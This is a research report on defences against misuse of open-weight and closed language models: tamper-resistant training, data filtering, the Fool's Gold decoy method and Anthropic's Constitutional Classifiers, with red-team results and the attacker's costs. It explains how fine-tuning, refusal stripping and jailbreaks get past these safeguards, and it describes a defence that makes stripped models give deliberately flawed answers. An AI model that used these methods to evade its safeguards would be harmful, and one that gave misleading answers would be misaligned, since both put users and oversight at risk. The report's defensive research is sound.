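They then tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks and the other two against 24, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy.

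| Hazardous subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best rival method after attacks | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests to the defended model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The defence also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

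The last column of the table shows the main drawback for the developer. General knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a heavy loss for a company that wants people to choose its model. A milder setting for biology left general knowledge at 62.5%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 39.9% after attacks. The stronger setting kept that accuracy 4.7 points lower, but general knowledge was also 7.8 points lower.

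At this size, the training ran on only eight A100 graphics processors. But it simulated 48,000 steps of attack (750 cycles of 64 steps), 96 times as many as the assumed attacker takes. Tamirisa and colleagues list the cost of scaling the method to larger models as an unsolved problem.

### The durability study

The TAR team at first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 test attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked the claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Using the TAR team's released model and code, they ran three of the team's attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. The published results fell within the range of these runs. But an attacker can keep the best run, and for all three attacks that run brought accuracy on the biology questions back above 60%, not far below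 the undefended model's.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used standard training software instead of the TAR team's own. A slight change to the training settings made an unreliable attack succeed consistently. RepNoise, a second defence, failed in much the same ways.

Changing the evaluation could also reverse the conclusion, even without an attack. The first released version of TAR scored close to chance on the biology questions in the usual test. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and had people read the full answers, it scored above 45%. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Further training on material TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the hazardous knowledge, so the method had hidden that knowledge without removing it.

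Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 original attacks on the biology version, 20 were variations on one approach, and only two were of the kind that most clearly defeated TAR. As an invented example, suppose 26 attacks recover 30% accuracy and two recover 65%. The average of 32.5% makes the defense look successful, but any attacker who tries a few methods gets 65%.

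The TAR team accepted part of this. In a revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report that their supposedly harmless training data contained hazardous material, and that a bug in a common software library had made the test attacks present examples in the same orders used in training. After they fixed both problems, the defence held for 500 steps regardless of the order of the examples, but results at 1,000 steps varied. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

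*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps on a model with 7 billion weights cost about $200. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) achieved resistance to that many steps by filtering the training data. At the same price per step, 500 steps cost about $10. TAR may still stop people who fine-tune a model carelessly, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it raises costs in some cases. They suggest that developers make narrower claims, like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. One such rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That delay is useful in a building where guards may arrive, but an attacker can work on a downloaded model without interruption.

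### Attacks that need no training

TAR's designers assumed that attackers would retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known methods that need little compute and no training. The tests used an 8-billion-weight Llama model protected by either TAR or SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability.

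Before the attacks, the SEAM model answered at most 2% of the harmful requests in each of three collections. After the more effective of the two attacks, it answered 73%, 93% and 96%, not much less than the undefended model under the same attack. TAR resisted better, answering 26% of the first collection. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for the other two collections, 33% or 77% for one and 62% or 68% for the other.

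These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. With only ten variants, chosen beforehand, success against SEAM was still 70%, 93% and 96%, so using fewer variants made almost no difference. Against TAR, success fell to 15%, 61% and 52%.

Part of TAR's advantage may come from damage to the model. The TAR version scored 47.4% on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues trained their own copy of TAR, using simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, so the result may not hold for the original. When they combined TAR with training against the new attack, the defence still failed on 67% of requests after that attack and on 43% after fine-tuning.

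*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it more cheaply in other ways. A defence that makes retraining cost $10,000 does not raise the cost of breaking the model's safeguards if a $5 edit also removes them.

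### Fool's Gold

In August 2026, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure proposed a defense, described in *Fool's Gold* (2026), that misleads attackers who remove a model's refusals. The model refuses dangerous requests as usual, but once someone strips its refusals, it gives fluent, confident answers in which a critical detail is often wrong. The method resembles the long-standing security practice of planting fake documents for intruders to steal, except that the false information is in the model's weights.

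As with TAR, the developer simulates attacks during training. The model learns to give false answers while the simulated attack is on and practises its normal refusals and harmless answers while it is off. In later rounds, the developer strips the current model's safeguards, collects its dangerous answers, and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones. Russinovich tested the principle with a harmless marker phrase instead of false answers. A model trained this way produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before an attack and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

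He then applied the full method to eight open-weight models, using chemical and biological requests. An answer had a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Once stripped, the seven models that met his criteria gave answers with such a flaw 51% to 90% of the time, 27 to 84 percentage points more often than stripped models without the defence. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so only 20% of the time.

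TAR raises the fixed cost of the first break, which people can share by passing the stripped model around. Fool's Gold leaves that cost unchanged but raises the marginal cost, because everyone who downloads the stripped model still has to find out which answers are true. Suppose an attacker can check an answer only by acting on it, and each attempt is independent. The expected number of attempts needed to get an answer without a fatal flaw is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of flawed answers. For Qwen3-14B, the defence raised f from 18.6% to 89.9%, and the number of attempts from 1.2 to 9.9. For Qwen3.5-27B, it raised f from 13.0% to 50.8%, and the number of attempts from 1.1 to 2.0. When each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, the eightfold increase for Qwen3-14B is a serious obstacle, and the smaller increase for Qwen3.5-27B is a minor one.

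However, attackers can compare answers instead of testing them one at a time. With 64 answers to the same question, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests he tried on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. If the attacker could also check individual details, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. Once somebody has verified an answer, others can share it, just as they share a stripped model.

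Russinovich also tried to repair the stripped Qwen3-14B by further training.

| Stripped Qwen3-14B | Answers with a fatal flaw | Critical details given correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 20.4% | 52% |
| With the defence, before repair | 83.4% | 16.3% |
| After a short repair with harmless material | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| After ten times as much of the same repair | 42.4% | 16.0% |
| After repair with hazardous answers from an outside source | 29.5% | 38.0% |
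| After repair with falsified versions of those answers | 86.7% | 14.8% |

Training on harmless material halved the rate of fatal flaws because the model omitted details or hedged where it had previously given wrong values. The share of correct details didn't change. Training on the outside answers restored some correct information, though less than the undefended model had. Training on the falsified answers restored none, so the attacker needs another source of correct information, and an attacker who has one has less need of this model.

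The defence has other limits, most of which Russinovich states himself. It works only for new models, because anyone who can download an undefended copy will use that instead. It does nothing against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. The error rates come from an automated grader, and adjusting them to match a human expert's judgements roughly halves the estimated benefit. A procedure that fails can also be more dangerous than one that works. In one audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' flawed outputs. The training is done once and takes about 30 hours for Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights.

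### Could it mislead legitimate users?

People who use the model as released should notice little difference. Refusal rates changed by no more than two percentage points, and general knowledge stayed about the same. On questions about ordinary laboratory protocols, the share of correct answers fell by an average of one point across seven models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did worse. Even without tampering, it gave specific wrong values about five points more often, which is a real defect for a chemist who relies on it for a temperature or a quantity.

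The risk is greater for people who use modified copies. Many of them may mean no harm, since most of the applications 10a Labs counted were not explicitly malicious. The model also gives false answers on subjects outside the training. In a test of other harmful requests that call for a procedure, 84% of the stripped Qwen3-14B's relevant answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 21% without the defence. A security company that strips a model for authorised testing could therefore get answers that sound confident but are wrong.

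Russinovich accepts that innocent users could be harmed and has not released any of the defended models. He says a release would need a notice on the model's page and some way of tracing the model's origin. A warning would not make the defence useless, because an attacker who knows that many answers are false still doesn't know which ones. But the developer can't make people who strip the safeguards from models and repackage them keep the warning, so the users most exposed to false answers are the least likely to see it.

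### Defending first

With all these defences, the developer commits to one at release, and attackers can then study the weights for as long as they like. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest response, which is to continue training. They reviewed 15 defences and ran the same fine-tuning attack on six of them, using four models and three training speeds. All 72 runs made the released model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one Llama model at the highest speed, the six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

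The defences gave some protection. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. But each defence had protected the model against an attacker of limited strength, and Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing enforces that limit after release.

The developer can simulate longer attacks, but TAR computes a new attack for every adjustment of the weights, which takes too much compute as the attacks get longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which uses less compute by calculating the total change that a long attack makes to the weights and reusing it for many adjustments. In the paper's own tests on a small Qwen model, attacks succeeded on 16% to 71% of harmful requests against PATCHER, depending on the attacker's data and the test, and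 on 72% to 97% against TAR. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, though a rival team's version on a different model may not show how well TAR can work. PATCHER's range matters more than the comparison with TAR, because the attacker chooses the data.

New attacks can only lower the cost of breaking a released model, and the cost also falls as computing becomes cheaper. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms bring the combined improvement to 4.2 times. To keep the cost of a break above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today ($10,000 × 1.4³) if only hardware improves, or about $740,000 if algorithms improve too. The second figure is probably too high, because the algorithmic gains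 are for training a model from scratch and may not reduce the cost of retraining an existing one as much. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the essay's $200 estimate.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can still fix the weaknesses it finds. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found a kind of attack that defeated an early version, so they added it to their simulated attacks. This reduced the model's accuracy on the biology questions after that kind of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. The same fix made after release would not have protected copies already downloaded.

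## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training and TAR start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead remove text containing that knowledge before training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take more data and computation than undoing a refusal. The most detailed public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

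### How the filter works

The team trained its models on about 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), then on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked instructions. It wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for this knowledge, it used the subjects of a public multiple-choice test, which are related but fairly harmless.

The filter has two stages. The first is a simple text search that checks every document for terms on a blocklist. To build the blocklist, a language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects, and 6,178 of those terms made the final list. Documents with fewer than two blocklisted terms go straight into the training data, as 91.6% of the web documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to discard.

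A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.4% of the web documents. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using the classifier keeps some of that harmless text but also lets more of the hazardous text through.

### What filtering cost and what it removed

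Each model has 6.9 billion weights and took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many.

Filtering looks like a larger share of training when measured in chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train a model. Both figures can be right if the chips did little arithmetic for much of the filtering run, but a developer who rents chips pays by the hour. At $3 an hour, filtering would cost about $8,600 and training about $47,000. The developer can reuse the filtered data for later models, which lowers the cost per model.

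The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous subjects.

| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subjects, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Hazardous subjects, without seeing the other answers | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
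| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The second row is probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model that sees all four answers can often guess from their wording. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, but some clues may remain.

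General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last column comes mostly from one reading test, where the score rose by 4.7 points for no obvious reason, so differences of a point or two between these models mean little.

None of the models was very capable. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one got half the questions on the original hazard test right, and did not turn them into chatbots. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the training runs. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. She said companies could afford it but reveal little about their training data.

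### The price of 10,000 steps

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless text also quickly defeated circuit breaking, but the filtered models did not regain any hazardous knowledge that way, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

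The usual estimate of the work involved in training is six operations per weight per token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ weights) × (3.05 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the attack takes 31,500 seconds, or just under nine hours. At $3 to $5 an hour, the attack costs $26 to $44. The team's training software used about 8.3 operations per weight per token, because it repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate the attack would take about 12 hours and cost $36 to $61.

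*Deep Ignorance* reports that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take the 17 hours to cover all four attack runs, and estimate that one run takes nearly 10 chip-hours and costs $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170. They also assume that the model recovers what it lost at 10,000 steps, whereas *Deep Ignorance* claims only that its models resist up to that point. Full recovery could therefore cost somewhat more than these estimates.

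Ten thousand steps is far more than the few hundred that broke earlier defences, but it still costs an attacker only tens of dollars, because a hundred steps of this attack cost less than a dollar. The paper accepts that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Steps also differ in size. These averaged about 30,500 tokens each, and an attacker who puts more text into each step needs fewer of them. Dollar costs are easier to compare, and the defender's were higher than the attacker's, since building and running the filter took about 21 times as many operations as the attack.

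The price rises with the size of the model. If 305 million tokens were also enough for a model with a trillion weights, the same calculation would give about 1,270 chip-hours, or $3,800 to $6,400, which a small organisation could afford. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which would lower the price.

### The price of data and skill

These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable text to train on. The team had a collection of 24,453 papers that other researchers had put together along with the test. Those researchers reported spending more than $200,000 on their project, which also covered other subjects. From this, *Deep Ignorance* infers that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. If the data cost $30,000, the chips would account for less than 1% of the total cost.

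That guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute, and according to the paper, nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset relates to its usefulness in an attack. The team did not publish the text its filter had removed, as a precaution.

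Assembling a dataset is a fixed cost, like finding a jailbreak. A good dataset can be reused on every new open-weight model, whereas a stripped model is a copy of just one. If 1,000 people shared a $30,000 dataset, each would pay $30. Expertise is harder to share, and a person who can tell which papers matter and which are wrong may already know enough to have little use for the model. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who have money for chips but don't know the subject, as long as nobody has assembled the dataset for them.

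In some fields, the data needed to restore a filtered ability is free. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then measured the cost of restoring the lost ability. For their largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79. Data added little to the cost because most of the relevant sequences are public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights, but for models of this kind, filtering adds less than $80 to the cost of misuse.

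### Filtering in larger models

A defence that worked only in small models would be of little use, so several later studies trained models of different sizes to see whether its effect changed with size. In the studies that disclose the sizes, no model has more than 5 billion weights, which makes them all smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance* and far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

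Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest one was so poor at medicine that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that filtering "scales favorably".

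The figure of 7,000 measures how slowly a model learns medicine from filtered data. An attacker starts with a finished model and adds medical text, so he doesn't have to repeat that training. In Rathi and Radford's attacks, undoing the word-by-word filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard method for erasing knowledge after training, while undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the computing used to train them.

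The result also depends heavily on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, every 50 steps, trained the model not to predict some of the removed text. They counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with a billion weights, protected by filtering alone, reached that point after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model that also had the training against removed text took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

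At the speed assumed above, one chip would process the first amount in less than two seconds and the second in about half a minute. This doesn't show that the model regains medical expertise that quickly, because predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model picks up quickly. Even after a much longer attack, the model with the extra protection did worse on medical questions than the one that had only been filtered. The figure of 100,000 tokens is about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so a token count means little unless the test of recovery is stated with it.

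Anthropic has published one experiment on filtering out weapons-related knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data and lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss on other tests. Their most accurate classifier was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller one. They did not report the model's size or test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

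### Knowledge the filter cannot keep out

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if it is supplied in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions, written with the help of another model and asked with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This matters more now that models routinely search the web. *Deep Ignorance* argues that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. That is true of simple facts, but less so if the model can combine and explain sources that the user could find but not understand.

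Besides leaving out dangerous knowledge, the team tried mixing false biology into the training data, with an aim similar to that of Fool's Gold. The false documents did little to slow the attacks and often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they familiarised it with the subject.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can leave a model lastingly ignorant of a whole scientific field, but not of narrow topics within one. Filtering also does little to prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't require specialised facts. The researchers describe one filtering attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, as ineffective, and complain that developers rarely say how much data they removed.

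Cybersecurity is especially difficult because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Removing all the relevant data would make the model a worse programmer, and removing only what programmers don't need would leave much of the danger. Developers are trying anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. A possible compromise is to offer two versions and reserve the complete one for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a way to confine chosen subjects to separate parts of a model, so that one training run can replace many runs on filtered data. A developer could then remove the sensitive parts before publishing the weights.

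The most serious doubt about filtering is that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training data. A more capable model might similarly learn a dangerous subject from a few documents the filter missed, or infer it from chemistry and biology that no sensible filter would remove. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and it can't be answered by tests on models with 6.9 billion weights and no training in reasoning. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering, which has so far grown with model size, could shrink again in sufficiently capable models. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a classifier more text to detect the problem in. This helps only on a closed service, where the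 provider runs the classifier.

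## Anthropic's classifiers for a closed model

Anthropic uses classifiers to safeguard its closed model Claude and has published detailed tests of them, including their costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which is meant only to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How the classifiers learn

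The constitution in the name is a list of rules on what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic gives the rules to a model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, which writes requests in each category and answers them. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. It then adds harmless text from paid contractors and trains two classifiers on the whole collection.

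The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can write a new rule and generate examples without waiting for real attacks. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers block too much.

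Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed on a sample of the red-teamers' attacks. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Safety training did little here, partly because many of the attackers had reworded their questions to look innocent. If someone obtained the weights and ran the model without the classifiers, these attacks would again succeed 14% of the time.

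### The first red-team test

Anthropic recruited its attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, among them academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave them ten questions about weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, and a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten. An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would write, and the answer counted if it earned at least half the score. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and then try once more, which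 is more help than a real attacker would get.

From its usage logs, Anthropic estimates that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker could have exploited the bug too.

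Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 to people who filled in surveys about their hours. That comes to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval. Under Schechter's method, an unclaimed reward sets a lower bound on the cost to break, but this bound is weak because people with the right skills can earn far more than $20 an hour elsewhere, and participants had no reason to look for a stronger attack once they had reached half the detail.

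A bigger problem is that the system they attacked was unusable. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and its classifiers were built from the same large model they guarded. Anthropic then made a more lenient version from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

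That last result came from automated tests, and the lenient version covered only chemical weapons. With the broader rules used in the red-team test, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours is therefore not the one with low running costs.

### A week in public

Anthropic next ran an eight-question public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for finding universal jailbreaks, nearly universal jailbreaks or multiple jailbreaks.

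The challenge adds an upper bound on the cost of a break to the first test's lower bound. Anthropic paid $55,000 for all four teams' work, an average of $13,750 each, so breaking the demonstration system cost no more than that. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

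Simon Willison, a software developer who blogged about the first test, was disappointed that only a single universal jailbreak counted as a win. He argued that a method that answers some of the questions would already reveal worrying gaps. Participants did find such methods, since more than 30 reports included a usable answer to the easiest question.

### Does a long task protect the defender?

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they are worried about novices. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs help at many points and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so an occasional success is not enough. They illustrate this with a simple model of a task with N sequential steps. At each step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% comes from the best participant's result, six questions out of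 ten.

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all N steps is 0.6ᴺ. That is 7.8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long tasks, but they stress that this probability model is only an illustration.

Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak who succeeds at one step will very likely succeed at the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 attackers have a method that works at every step and the other 40 have no working method. The average success rate at each step is still 60%, but 60% of the attackers now complete all ten steps, about a hundred times as many as the formula predicts. The calculation therefore holds only if nobody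 has a universal jailbreak, and the public challenge showed that people could find one.

The test results also depart from independence in the other direction. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question. The best participant got answers to six of the ten questions, which is different from having a 60% chance on each, and would have been stuck on any task that required all ten.

Two other changes help the attacker, and both depend on expertise. Someone who already knows how to do seven of the ten steps needs the model for only three, and the chance of passing all three is 0.6³, or 21.6%. Someone who can recognise a bad answer can also try again. With three independent tries per step, the chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of passing all ten rises to 52%. This second calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because the 60% already includes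 everything the best participant submitted. The argument that having many steps protects against misuse is therefore good for novices but poor for a trained scientist with a single gap to fill.

### The January 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking Anthropic's existing classifiers again. They found that attackers could get past them by making the request and the answer each look harmless when read separately. These attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive worse answers, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

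The first remedy was a single classifier that checks the request and the answer together, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, Anthropic then added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the full classifier. False alarms in the first stage don't turn into refusals, because that stage only decides what the full classifier checks.

The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals Claude already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make the decision.

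| System | Computation, with the old pair as 100 | Traffic refused | Serious breaks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a full one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, then a full classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

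A serious break here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computation relative to the compute-heavy classifier in the second row. Relative to the old pair, the reduction is still large, at about 29-fold. They compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own table puts the old pair at 0.073%, which makes the improvement smaller. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the blocked requests must have been real attempts at misuse, so the share of wrongful refusals is lower than 0.05%.

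The evidence on security is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The low count could be due to chance. If the final system had been exactly as weak as the old pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the rewards changed over time.

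The time needed to find a break doesn't rise steadily from one system to the next either. The old pair had four universal jailbreaks, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The single exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. The bounty programme found none in the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic designed and graded the contests in the table, so they need to be checked against outside tests of Claude, such as FAR.AI's, which put dollar prices on breaking four closed models.

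### The defender's bill

The cost of computation grows with the number of requests, whereas an attacker pays for a search once. Suppose, using invented figures, that each answer costs one cent to produce and an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour. The older system had a reported overhead of 23.7% in 2025. Taking 3.5% of that gives about 0.83% for the successor. This is approximate because the "old pair" in the 2026 comparison was not identical to the 2025 system.

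| | 10 million requests a day | 100 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the answers, per year | $36.5 million | $365 million |
| Classifiers at 23.7%, per year | $8.7 million | $86.5 million |
| Classifiers at 0.83%, per year | $0.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Requests refused per day at 0.38% | 38,000 | 380,000 |
| Requests refused per day at 0.05% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| A 30-hour search by an attacker | $3,000 | $3,000 |

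The one successful red-teamer needed 30 hours, but an attacker who doesn't know in advance whether he will succeed should expect to spend more. Participants spent a combined 1,736 hours per serious break, or $173,600 at the same rate of $100 an hour. Neither figure depends on how many customers Claude has.

Revenue grows with traffic along with the cost of the classifiers, so they cost the same share of each sale at any size. Larger providers also gain more from research that lowers the overhead. At 100 million requests a day, moving from the older overhead to the newer one saves about $83 million a year, enough to pay for a large research team. A provider with 100,000 requests a day would save about $83,000, which might not pay for one engineer. Small companies that host open-weight models are therefore unlikely to develop their own filters of this kind, though they could adopt a published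 method.

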